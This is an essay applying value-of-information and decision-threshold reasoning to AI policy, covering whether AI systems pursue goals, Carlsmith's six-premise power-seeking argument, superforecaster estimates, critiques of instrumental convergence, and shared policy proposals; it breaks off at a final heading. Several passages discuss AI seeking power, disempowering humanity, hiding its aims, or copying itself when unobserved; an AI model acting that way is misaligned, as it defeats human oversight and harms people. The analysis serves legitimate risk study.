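The numbers in these cases are invented, except for three risk estimates taken from the forecasting study. The first three cases are about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals of their own, and the fourth is about whether they have feelings about those goals.

Suppose the accident-reporting rule removes 2 per cent of the risk and costs one hundred-thousandth as much as the catastrophe. Its threshold is then 0.00001 / 0.02, or 0.05 per cent. One legislator would put the risk at 20 per cent if she learned that AI systems will pursue their own goals, and at 0.12 per cent if she learned that they won't. (These were the final medians of the concerned and sceptical groups in the study.) It is hard to imagine a much stronger belief crux, but the answer has no decision value because both estimates are above the threshold and she would vote for the rule either way.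 She might fight harder for it if she thought the risk was high, since its net benefit is about 285 times greater at 20 per cent (0.00399 of the catastrophe's cost) than at 0.12 per cent (0.000014). Two legislators who hold these estimates today could also both vote for the rule. But Claire, the participant in the study who put the risk at 0.0000001 per cent, should vote against it.

Now suppose the proposal is a long pause in building more capable systems. It would halve the risk at a cost of 0.025, which gives a threshold of 5 per cent. A second legislator thinks AI systems are as likely as not to pursue their own goals. She puts the risk at 20 per cent if they do and 2 per cent if they don't, so her overall estimate is 11 per cent. If she has to choose now, she should support the pause, which has an expected net benefit of

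0.5 × 0.11 − 0.025 = 0.03

If she could learn the answer first, she would support the pause only if the systems will have their own goals. In that case, the pause is worth 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.025 = 0.075. If they won't, she would vote against it and gain nothing. Her expected benefit is then 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0375, compared with 0.03 without the answer, so the answer is worth 0.0375 − 0.03 = 0.0075. The answer helps only if it saves her from an unnecessary pause, which would leave her 0.025 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.015 worse off. Without the answer, she has an even chance of making that mistake, which gives the same value of 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.0075.

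For this legislator, the question is both a belief crux and an action crux, but a change that makes it a stronger belief crux doesn't necessarily make it a stronger action crux. The table shows the effect of changing only her starting probability that AI systems will pursue their own goals.

| Chance that systems pursue their own goals | Overall risk estimate | Choice without the answer | Expected movement in the estimate | Decision value of the answer |
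|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9% | No pause | 1.7 points | 0.00375 |
| 16.7% | 5% | Either | 5 points | 0.0125 |
| 50% | 11% | Pause | 9 points | 0.0075 |
| 90% | 18.2% | Pause | 3.2 points | 0.0015 |

The answer moves her estimate most when she is evenly split, but it is worth most when her risk estimate is exactly at the threshold, because then she doesn't know which way to vote. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* cites a similar result for choices between accepting and rejecting an option. With some restrictions on how the probabilities may vary, perfect information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the two.

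Finding out usually costs something, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) accounts for this with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth its cost and risk only between the two. If research that settled the question about AI goals cost 0.004, the legislator should wait for it only if her overall risk estimate was between about 3 and 15 per cent. At 18 per cent she should vote for the pause straight away, even if she would find the research interesting.

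In the third case, the answer leaves the risk estimate alone and still changes the decision. A donor puts the risk at 10 per cent whether or not AI systems will pursue their own goals, because she thinks that systems without goals would be just as dangerous in careless or malicious hands. She can fund one of two programmes, each at a cost of 0.01. The first removes 40 per cent of the risk if the systems have goals and does nothing otherwise, and the second does the reverse. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, either programme has an expected net benefit of

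0.5 × 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.01

If she learned the answer, she could pick the right programme and expect 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.03. The answer is therefore worth 0.02 to her, more than it was worth to the second legislator at any starting probability. But a survey that measured only how much the answer would change her estimate would give it a score of zero.

Her 10 per cent is the risk if she funds neither programme. If she included the effect of her funding, her estimate would be 8 per cent if she chose a programme blindly and 6 per cent if she knew which one to choose. Learning the answer would therefore lower her estimate indirectly, by letting her fund the right programme. Researchers who ask for a risk estimate rarely say whether people should include the effect of their own response. This choice hardly matters for a single donor, but it might for a government.

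Finally, a question can be neither kind of crux. If a legislator voting on the reporting rule thinks the danger depends entirely on what AI systems do, learning whether those systems have feelings about their goals wouldn't change her estimate of the danger or her vote. The same question could well be an action crux if she were voting on whether to give machines legal protection.

### Changing the options, the stakes or the budget

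Each of these results depends on the available options as well as the question. If the legislature considering the reporting rule could also vote for the pause, two legislators with estimates of 20 and 0.12 per cent would no longer agree about what to do. Both would still want the rule, but only the first would want the pause, which has a threshold of 5 per cent. Whether AI systems will pursue their own goals would then be an action crux for a legislator whose estimate would be 20 or 0.12 per cent depending on the answer. Someone who says that a dispute has no practical importance may be considering only a few options.

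A longer list of options can also remove an action crux. The donor faced a hard choice because she could fund only one programme. If she could fund both, she would be sure of removing 40 per cent of the risk at a cost of 0.02, for a net benefit of 0.02. Learning which programme works would then be worth only 0.01, because it would only save her the price of the useless one, and it would be worth nothing if both programmes were free.

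A conditional law has a similar effect. Suppose the second legislator could vote for a law that orders a pause if evaluators find that AI systems pursue their own goals, and otherwise leaves companies alone. With reliable evaluators and time to act on their findings, this law would do as well as a pause if the systems pursue their own goals and as well as no pause if they don't. She could vote for it without knowing the answer. But the evaluators would still have to find out, and the 0.0075 she would have gained by learning the answer before the vote now depends on their getting it right.

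The same risk estimate can also justify a measure for one body and not for another. A treaty that stopped every company might halve the risk, while a single company that stopped alone might remove only a twentieth of it, because its competitors would carry on. If a measure had to cut the risk by at least 2.5 percentage points to be justified, the treaty would be justified at a risk of 5 per cent or more, and stopping alone at 50 per cent or more. A company director who put the risk at 10 per cent could therefore sign a petition for the treaty and still approve a new training run without contradicting herself, though she may be wrong about what her competitors would do.

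This is also why the two donors who both put the risk at 10 per cent could disagree about funding a campaign to stop AI development. The risk threshold for funding it might be 5 per cent if a halt would hold and 50 per cent if it wouldn't. A finding about whether governments could enforce a halt would show the donors which side of the threshold they were on, even if their estimate of the risk without a halt did not change.

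Budgets behave differently from votes. A legislator can't pass three-fifths of a bill, but a foundation can give AI safety 60 per cent of its money. Suppose it has $100 million to divide between AI safety and other causes, with diminishing returns in both. In one simple version, with logarithmic returns, the best share for AI safety is

p / (p + 0.1)

where 0.1 is the weight the foundation gives to the other causes. At a risk of 10 per cent, AI safety gets half the money. At 11 per cent it gets about 52.4 per cent, so one extra point of risk moves $2.4 million. The two estimates that led to the same vote on the reporting rule lead to very different grants here, about $67 million at 20 per cent and $1.2 million at 0.12.

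As Skyrms explains, Ramsey's unpublished note is about a decider who adjusts continuous quantities instead of picking from a short list. Ramsey assumed that the best setting depends on whether the uncertain proposition is true. Under those conditions, any evidence that changes the proposition's probability is worth something, however small the change, because the probability doesn't have to cross a threshold before the best choice changes.

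Strictly speaking, this may make every belief crux an action crux for a foundation, at least if the answer changes how much good its money would do. In practice, though, many budget decisions have thresholds, partly because learning something that moves the risk estimate only slightly is worth very little. In the example, the benefit of learning grows roughly with the square of the movement, so moving by one point is worth only about a hundredth as much as moving by ten. Grants also can't always be adjusted by small amounts, since a research group can't hire 2.4 per cent of a scientist. And a foundation that plans once a year may not reopen its plans for one point of risk.

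### Fifteen per cent against five

People rarely state the thresholds behind their views on AI strategy. One exception is *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a post that first appeared on the forum LessWrong. Its author, who calls himself Ray, had argued for years with employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He understood the company's strategy at the time to be staying at the frontier of AI to have a say in policy, using roughly human-level AI to help make stronger systems safe, and encouraging the West to race ahead of totalitarian states.

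Ray's main objection was that this makes sense only if superalignment, the task of making AI systems behave as intended when they are far more capable than people, isn't too hard. He put the chance that it is very hard at 60 per cent or more. He could see how a reasonable person might give as little as a 15 per cent chance to the narrower claim that it would require a pause of 10 to 30 years. But even at 15 per cent, he thought it would be "pretty crazy" to be so focused on racing.

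According to Ray, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed that a 15 per cent chance that a pause of ten years or more is needed would be a crux, but he put the chance at about 5 per cent. Ray conceded that if he believed 5 per cent, he would be unsure how to weigh the danger from AI itself against the danger of catastrophic misuse. Ray was delighted to find such a clear disagreement, and called it a double crux.

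This is Ray's account of the conversation, so it gives only one side. He includes a later comment from Hatfield-Dodds, who on reflection would still endorse 2 to 5 per cent for that exact claim. Hatfield-Dodds added that he might give a much higher probability to a different claim, that superalignment will in practice take years of sequential research with models stronger than those available at the time. Some of the gap therefore seems to depend on the wording. Someone who expects several years of slow research with strong models and someone who expects a ten-year halt may agree about the difficulty, but they would give a company different advice.

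If the exchange went as Ray describes, it was unusually productive. Neither of them had to convince the other that a long pause was more likely than not to be necessary. They disagreed about whether an unlikely possibility was unlikely enough to accept, and they had found numbers on either side of the point where the strategy should change. Pauker and Kassirer's formula shows what these numbers imply. Let B be the net benefit of giving up the race if superalignment does need a long pause, and H the net harm of giving it up if it doesn't. A threshold of 5 per cent means that B is 19 times H, and a threshold of 15 per cent means that it is about 5.7 times H. Ray's uncertainty at 5 per cent puts his ratio somewhere near 19. If Hatfield-Dodds supported the company's strategy at 5 per cent and would have opposed it at 15, his ratio was between the two. (Neither man gave such a ratio, so this is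 only what their figures imply if each was weighing expected costs and benefits.)

The estimates rested on arguments that they hadn't settled. Ray suspected that Anthropic's employees had biased reasons for their low numbers, but admitted that making a decisive case against them was harder than he had expected. Drake Thomas, another employee speaking for himself, accepted that extremely powerful systems would be dangerous. But he thought the important question was whether moderately powerful AI could help align slightly more powerful AI, step by step, until it could help end the period of greatest danger. A finding about where that process would fail might move someone's estimate from 5 per cent to 15, or from 15 to 5.

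One reason Ray expected alignment to be hard was that any system able to make scientific breakthroughs quickly would have to think in terms much like having goals and achieving them. An Anthropic employee who read a draft disagreed, at least about long-term goals, and saw no serious barrier to systems that do excellent research as a series of local tasks and stop if something looks unsafe. If the employee is right, a long pause is less likely to be necessary. It isn't clear from the exchange how much less likely, since Ray had several other reasons for expecting difficulty.

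### When agreement on the facts isn't enough

An action crux is a question that some finding could answer. People can also disagree about what to do because they want different things, and then there may be no finding that would settle it. For example, two legislators might both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3 per cent and agree that a pause would halve it. They might also agree about how long a pause would delay new medicines and how much income people would lose. The first legislator thinks these losses are as bad as 0.01 of a catastrophe, so she supports a pause if the risk is above 2 per cent, and she votes for it. The second puts the losses at 0.025 of a catastrophe, which raises his threshold to 5 per cent, and he votes against the pause. More research on AI risk would bring them to agree only if it moved their shared estimate below 2 per cent or above 5.

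The philosopher Charles Stevenson called this a disagreement in attitude and distinguished it from disagreement in belief. Most moral arguments involve both. According to Oxford University Press's summary of one of his essays, he thought attitudes have the leading role because they determine which disputed beliefs are relevant and whether the dispute is over. Science can usually settle the disputed beliefs, and this often brings attitudes closer, but people might agree on every fact and still want different things.

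Stevenson's first point explains why two people can't always make a shared list of action cruxes. Someone who fears a totalitarian state with powerful AI almost as much as extinction will want to know who is ahead in the race, while someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse may hardly care. They could hold identical beliefs about China and superalignment and still disagree about which question to spend the next year researching.

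An individual can be in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson* notes that a moral problem can be one person's uncertainty as well as a disagreement between people. Ray's hesitation at 5 per cent looks partly like this, because knowing the exact probability of each danger wouldn't by itself tell him how much worse one was than the other.

It is easy to mistake a factual disagreement for one about values, because a single number such as c combines the two. Djulbegovic and colleagues separate them in medical decisions by multiplying a treatment's harm by a number for how much the patient minds that harm compared with the disease. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2 per cent of patients and prevents 80 per cent of clots. For a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking if the risk of a clot is above 2.5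 per cent. For one who thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold is 5 per cent. A trial can measure how often the drug causes bleeds and prevents clots, but only the patient can say how bad a bleed is compared with a clot.

The two legislators could do the same with the pause, first checking whether they expect the same delay to the same medicines, then comparing how much that delay matters to them. If one had been picturing a two-year pause and the other a twenty-year one, they would have found an action crux after all.

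The philosopher Allan Gibbard later described a third kind of disagreement, over plans. In his example, Jack needs water from a well at the top of a hill but might fall and injure his head on the way. Two observers who aren't going up the hill themselves can still disagree about whether the water is worth the risk in Jack's position. Most people who argue about AI policy are in a similar situation. They don't run a laboratory or vote on bills, but they have views on what they would do if they did, so one can ask them which findings would change their plans. Unlike a legislator, though, they won't face the consequences of a careless answer.

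Philosophers still argue about whether having different attitudes or plans is enough to make a disagreement. *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, which criticises both Stevenson's account and Gibbard's, proposes that two people disagree only if they have different attitudes and some project they share gives at least one of them a reason to change. Two legislators trying to write a law together have such a project. They could agree to a six-month pause, or to one that ends automatically unless the legislature renews it, without agreeing on how bad a delay to new medicines would be.

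## How much AI goal-directedness moves estimates of risk

The legislator who was unsure about the pause would put the risk at 20 per cent if AI systems will pursue their own goals and at 2 per cent if they won't. That 18-point gap was only an illustration. People who publish risk estimates seldom give separate figures for the two cases, so to find a realistic gap we need an argument that runs from AI goals to catastrophe, with a probability for each step.

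*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written while Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, focuses on AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent what they would gain from having more power over people. Such systems are called strategic planners here. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans but isn't a strategic planner, because it models only the game of Go.

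His six premises are about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build strategic planners: 65 per cent.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40 per cent.
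4. Some of those deployed will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total: 65 per cent.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 per cent.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it would destroy humanity's long-term potential: 95 per cent.

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

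He didn't want anyone to rely heavily on the first figure either. When he gave the premises low and high probabilities, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also worried that multiplying many steps biases the answer downwards, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. A version with three premises still came to about 5 per cent, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six. The numbers record one person's view in 2021, but they are useful here because they show which steps matter to the total.

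### Varying the premise about incentives

The second premise is closest to Toner's question about whether AI will remain a tool. Carlsmith used "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest ones are made of flammable wood, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants them to be flammable. So the premise covers three possibilities: planning towards objectives is useful, training a planner is the most efficient way to automate some other task, or planning emerges in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants it. Carlsmith put the most weight on the first.

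He held back 20 per cent mostly because companies might be able to do without strategic planners, perhaps by using many specialised systems. He thought that people have a poor record when they predict that an AI will need some human ability because humans use it for the same task.

With the other premises fixed, the product is 6.4 per cent multiplied by the probability of the second premise, about incentives, so it is 6.4 per cent if that probability is 100 per cent, 3.2 at 50 per cent and 0.6 at 10 per cent. Someone with Carlsmith's original numbers who became certain of the incentives would move up by only 1.3 points, while someone who ruled them out would lose nearly the whole 5.1. The formula for expected movement gives about 2 points. The estimate can rise less than it can fall because Carlsmith already thought the incentives likely, so more confidence in them can't explain most of his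 later rise to above 10 per cent.

"Nearly" is needed because people might build strategic planners without strong incentives, for instance out of scientific curiosity. The three-premise version, which leaves out incentives, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It puts the chance that alignment is difficult at 35 per cent instead of 40. If the two versions are consistent, the third premise has about a 15 per cent chance of being true without strong incentives, since 0.80 × 40 + 0.20 × 15 = 35.

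In 2021 Carlsmith counted the fact that existing systems weren't strategic planners as a small piece of evidence against the premise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists software agents next to chatbots among the ordinary forms of AI. An agent that can handle a long task isn't necessarily a strategic planner, but a 20 per cent chance that the premise is false now looks high. Even so, raising the premise's probability to 95 per cent would bring the product of all the premises' probabilities only to 6.1 per cent.

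The other premises also depend on goals. The first is about systems that by definition have objectives. The third and fourth are about power-seeking caused by problems with those objectives, and the fifth is about the same power-seeking on a larger scale. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) makes this clearer by restating the argument as the claim that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that some of these systems will seek power to achieve them. A person who doubts that the concept of goals applies to AI at all should therefore lower several of the probabilities together. Cutting the second premise to 50 per cent, the third to 20 and the fourth to 40 brings the product down to 1 per cent.

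### Where the superforecasters differed

In 2023 Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, asked a group of them for probabilities on the same six premises. Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise. The last column of the table shows what Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1 per cent would become if he used the superforecasters' figure for the premise in that row and kept his own for the rest.

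| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith's product with their figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic planners are possible | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| Power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| It disempowers humanity | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

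The superforecasters thought strategic planners, strong incentives to build them and trouble aligning them were all more likely than Carlsmith did. Multiplying the probabilities for these first three premises gives 42 per cent for them and 21 per cent for him. Their estimates fall well below his only from the fourth premise, and the largest difference, a factor of eight, is at the fifth. To bring the two sides together, it would probably help to ask whether people could still stop AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage. If the superforecasters were certain of strong incentives to build AI with goals, the product of all their figures would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23 per cent.

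When asked directly for the chance that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave 1 per cent, about five times that product, so the product doesn't quite reflect their considered view. In answer to another question, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6 per cent, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The sixth premise is partly an ethical question, which a good forecasting record does little to help answer. Without it, the products are 5.4 per cent for Carlsmith and 0.5 per cent for the superforecasters, still a tenfold difference.

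### From capability to dangerous goals

Critics of arguments like Carlsmith's have mostly challenged the earlier steps, where the superforecasters were less sceptical than he was. They question whether a very capable system must have goals, whether its goals would be bad, and whether it would seek power to achieve them.

Knowing that an AI system's preferences are coherent isn't enough to tell whether it will take over the world. Someone with incoherent preferences might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. They would pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with and less money. A system that never loses out like this acts as if it were maximising some utility function, which is an old reason for thinking that very capable systems must have goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that every possible behaviour maximises some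 utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to any history containing exactly those twitches and 0 to every other.

Shah's objection is right, but Carlsmith can accept it. He avoided relying on utility maximisation and excluded robots that twitch at random from his definition of planners. He bases the second premise on commercial demand. People want to run companies, win elections and design experiments, and a system is better at these tasks if it can predict the results of its actions and choose accordingly. Building everything from specialised parts might not avoid the problem. He imagines automating a chief executive with one system that predicts earnings, one that proposes plans, one that predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and one that splits the plan into tasks. Together the four systems pursue the company's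 earnings, though none does so by itself. Shah's objection should matter most to someone whose confidence in the second premise came from the theorems.

In a longer list of counterarguments published in 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that "goal-directed" covers everything from systems that loosely favour some outcome to ruthless maximisers, and that economic pressure might produce only the milder kind. Carlsmith had already named a similar confusion as one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. His defence is that a system only needs to resemble a planner closely enough for us to predict its behaviour by asking what would serve its objectives. This doesn't fully answer Grace, because a mild planner might stop being predictable in this way just when it had a chance to gain power, but we can still use it to decide what to look for.

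Grace also doubted that slightly wrong values would lead to disaster, since people's values differ from one another too. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, agrees, giving the example of an AI that cares slightly too much about humans drinking green tea. It would be misaligned by most definitions but would threaten nobody. He thinks the argument for disaster works only if the system cares far too little about disempowering people, or cares so much about something else that it would disempower them to get it.

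The usual reply is that small errors grow when a powerful system optimises for the wrong thing. Carlsmith cites a boat-racing AI that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. Designers can easily fix that, but he argues that such errors become harder to foresee as systems get better at finding solutions their designers hadn't thought of. Thorstad answers that no known example comes close to the error needed for a catastrophe, and that many involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand human morality far better. Using a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave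 sensible moral reasons.

The refusal shows that the model understands what people object to. But as Carlsmith had already argued, a system can understand what people want without pursuing it for its own sake, and a system with other aims would also have reason to give the right answer. Thorstad himself notes that a system hoping to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it. GPT-4o's answer to his question is therefore good evidence against the old picture of a literal-minded machine that misreads its instructions, but only weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do if it had the chance.

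Grace's broadest objection is that the argument would apply equally well to corporations. They can do things no individual can and often pursue aims that society doesn't share, yet they haven't taken over the world. Carlsmith replies that human abilities still limit corporations and human values still guide them, and that neither would be true of a corporation without humans. This reply is strong for companies with no people but weaker for companies that use AI while people remain in charge.

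The last link is from having goals to seeking power. Thorstad thinks the standard statement of instrumental convergence conflates the claim that power would help with many goals with the claim that many agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe also depends on a third, much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

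The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis, asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found some tendencies, including tendencies to protect its present desires and to make choices that leave it more choices later. He didn't find the other tendencies that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that those he did find support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

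A defender can reply that real AI systems won't have random desires or face an abstract decision problem. Money, computers and influence are useful for most things that companies will ask AI to do. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek. They learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps in their simulated world, although they were rewarded only for hiding or finding. He also thinks people's restraint depends a lot on their circumstances, since most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

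That reply is stronger against Gallow than against Thorstad, who needs only one exception. Many people would cross the street for the cheque but would not kill anyone for it. Whether an AI would show the same restraint depends on what else its training has led it to value, which brings the argument back to the third premise. A reader who thinks Thorstad is right about restraint might lower the probability of that premise from 40 to 10 per cent, which would reduce Carlsmith's product to 1.3 per cent without changing the probability that AI has goals.

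### Routes that need no AI goals

All these figures are for catastrophes caused by misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also describes two other sources of risk. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by building a biological weapon. The AI may work exactly as its designers intended. The other is systemic risk, in which AI concentrates power, leaves people without work or makes them dependent on it, though no single system behaves badly. Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to involve more than one source.

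In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a systemic route that they call gradual disempowerment. States and economies have served people's interests partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do that work, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want, and people lose the leverage of striking or refusing to serve. Growiec and Prettner explain that this may be hard to stop because a firm that prefers to keep humans in charge of its decisions could lose out to competitors that hand theirs to faster machines.

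Carlsmith thought AI that doesn't seek power is much less dangerous, because people can notice the harm and correct it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. This argument is the best reason to expect much more risk from AI with goals than from AI without them. It is less convincing for an engineered virus, which spreads without any goals, and Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that pathogens are a closer analogy. It is also less convincing for gradual disempowerment, because the institutions that would have to correct the problem no longer depend on people.

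As before, let q be the probability that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, p₁ the risk of catastrophe from all causes if they do, and p₀ the risk if they don't. Learning whether they will can change a person's estimate of the risk by at most p₁ − p₀, and by that much only if the person had been certain of the wrong answer.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, has figures for a worked example. If AGI arrives by 2070, it puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 11.7 per cent, made up of 5.7 per cent from losing control of an AI and 6.0 per cent from everything else, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI made more likely. Suppose that losing control requires an AI with goals, that the other dangers are the same either way, and that q is 80 per cent, as in Carlsmith's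 second premise. Then

p₁ = 5.7 / 0.80 + 6.0 = 13.1 per cent

p₀ = 6.0 per cent

Learning that AI systems will have their own goals would raise the risk estimate from 11.7 to 13.1 per cent, and learning that they won't would lower it to 6.0 per cent, still more than half the original estimate. The gap between the two outcomes is 7.1 percentage points.

The essay's inputs are rough. It starts from two forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website: a 38 per cent chance that the world's population falls by at least a tenth within a five-year period before 2100, and a 46 per cent chance that AI would be the cause if that happened. It multiplies them and divides by a 65 per cent chance of AGI by 2070, which gives about 26 per cent. That division assumes that no AI catastrophe would happen without AGI by 2070. The remaining inputs are the authors' own guesses about sixteen scenarios, and they advise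 others to test their claims independently.

The assumption that the other dangers stay the same is doubtful too. An AI with no goals of its own might help a terrorist as readily as a doctor, and people might hand over more decisions to systems they had no reason to fear. If that raised p₀ to 8 per cent, the gap would shrink to 5.1 points. The donor in the third invented case estimated 10 per cent either way, a gap of zero. The legislator's gap of 18 points is possible only for someone who thinks that AI with goals is very dangerous and that everything else about AI is fairly safe.

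### Banning the word "goal"

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is only about words. Both sides stop using the disputed word and try to find something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they can't, the dispute was verbal.

Two people who disagree about whether a chess program has a goal will probably find no difference in what they predict it will do. Both expect it to play good moves, and neither expects it to buy more computers. In the larger dispute over whether AI systems will be goal-directed, a ban on the word "goal" also has to cover "objective", "wants" and "trying", or people will have the same disagreement using those words.

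In a footnote, Carlsmith sketched an argument for expecting AI systems to gain power that nearly avoids assuming that they plan towards objectives. Suppose a system reliably brings about a certain type of outcome in many complicated circumstances, and gaining power would help bring about that outcome in some new circumstance. If the system's behaviour carries over, we should expect it to gain power there. He thought this argument was weaker if developers had trained the system to produce the outcome without any visible power-seeking, because that restraint might carry over too. He preferred his original version because the expectation that systems will plan towards objectives gives a reason to predict the behaviour in the first place.

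Several disagreements remain under the ban. People can still disagree about whether a system will stop or look for a workaround when someone blocks it from finishing its task, and whether a system that never copied itself or hid information during training would do so later, when it would help and nobody was watching. Thorstad and Carlsmith would probably still disagree about how far GPT-4o's good answer predicts the behaviour of a stronger successor. Different predictions about behaviour justify different estimates of risk. The ban affects the superforecasters' largest disagreement with Carlsmith least, because that disagreement is mainly about whether people would contain the damage.

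Some disputes about goals make no difference to estimates of risk. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, a mouse may want a particular piece of cheese or any cheese. If both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation the mouse will ever face, choosing between them can't change anyone's estimate of what it will do.

### Whether a mind adds anything

The sense of "goal" that requires a mind also seems not to matter to estimates of risk, because instrumental convergence doesn't depend on it. Someone who already knew how a system would behave in every circumstance would learn nothing more about the damage it would do by finding out that it had experiences. Nobody knows that much about future systems, so a person who thinks that only minds can plan flexibly could still treat evidence of a mind as evidence of dangerous behaviour, though a direct test of the behaviour would be better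 evidence.

The exception is the sixth premise. Carlsmith notes that people might be less pessimistic about a future run by AI if they thought the systems would be conscious and enjoy their existence. Someone who lowered that premise's probability from 95 to 50 per cent for this reason would reduce the product of the six probabilities from 5.1 to 2.7 per cent, while still expecting the same events. Their estimate of the risk of human extinction would not change.

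## The argument that preferred interventions stay the same either way

If the legislator who was unsure about the pause learned that AI systems will pursue their own goals, her estimate would rise from 11 to 20 per cent. One argument holds that there is still little else she should vote for that she would have rejected before, because the best cheap measures are worth adopting either way. The argument has four premises.

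1. Some interventions are worth their cost for anyone whose risk estimate is above a low threshold.
2. People who expect AI systems to have their own goals and people who don't are both above it.
3. These interventions respond to what AI systems do, whatever explains it.
4. They work about as well whether or not AI systems have goals.

If all four premises are true, the question about goals isn't an action crux for anyone deciding whether to adopt these measures, even if the answer would greatly change their estimate. The argument doesn't cover a long pause, which is too burdensome to satisfy the first premise.

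### Opponents who wrote an article together

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and then improves very fast. That same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it like a separate, highly autonomous species.

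That November, members of both groups published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They say no current system should control nuclear weapons, data centres, companies or government decisions on its own. They want developers of the most capable systems to be required to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine those systems during and at the end of training, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. Both groups want more technical expertise inside government and, in general, wider use of AI in the economy. They also agree that very rapid, secret progress inside a company would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it.

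None of this explicitly depends on whether AI systems have goals of their own, though at least one of the groups thinks the question is important. A few months earlier, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, had replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply mentions whether future AIs will behave like agents as an unknown that could be decisive for the risk. But it also says that both sides recommend transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation, and it calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". So for the AI Futures Project, the question looks like a belief crux but not an action crux for those four measures.

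The article is a deliberate list of agreements, so it doesn't show how much of AI policy the two groups would agree about. The two-day workshop it grew out of, in July 2025, is slightly better evidence, because participants, including Larsen and Kapoor, looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. But they were mostly looking for different predictions, and people who agree on those can still disagree about which laws to pass.

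Kokotajlo had earlier worked with another unlikely co-author, Dean Ball, a policy analyst sceptical of much proposed AI regulation. In October 2024 they published transparency proposals in *Time*. They wanted companies to tell the public when a model first showed a major new capability, to publish the goals and rules they train models to follow, and to explain why they think their systems are safe. They also wanted protection for employees who report dangers. The second proposal concerns the goals a company intends its models to have, which are worth knowing whether or not the models adopt them.

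### How low the threshold can go

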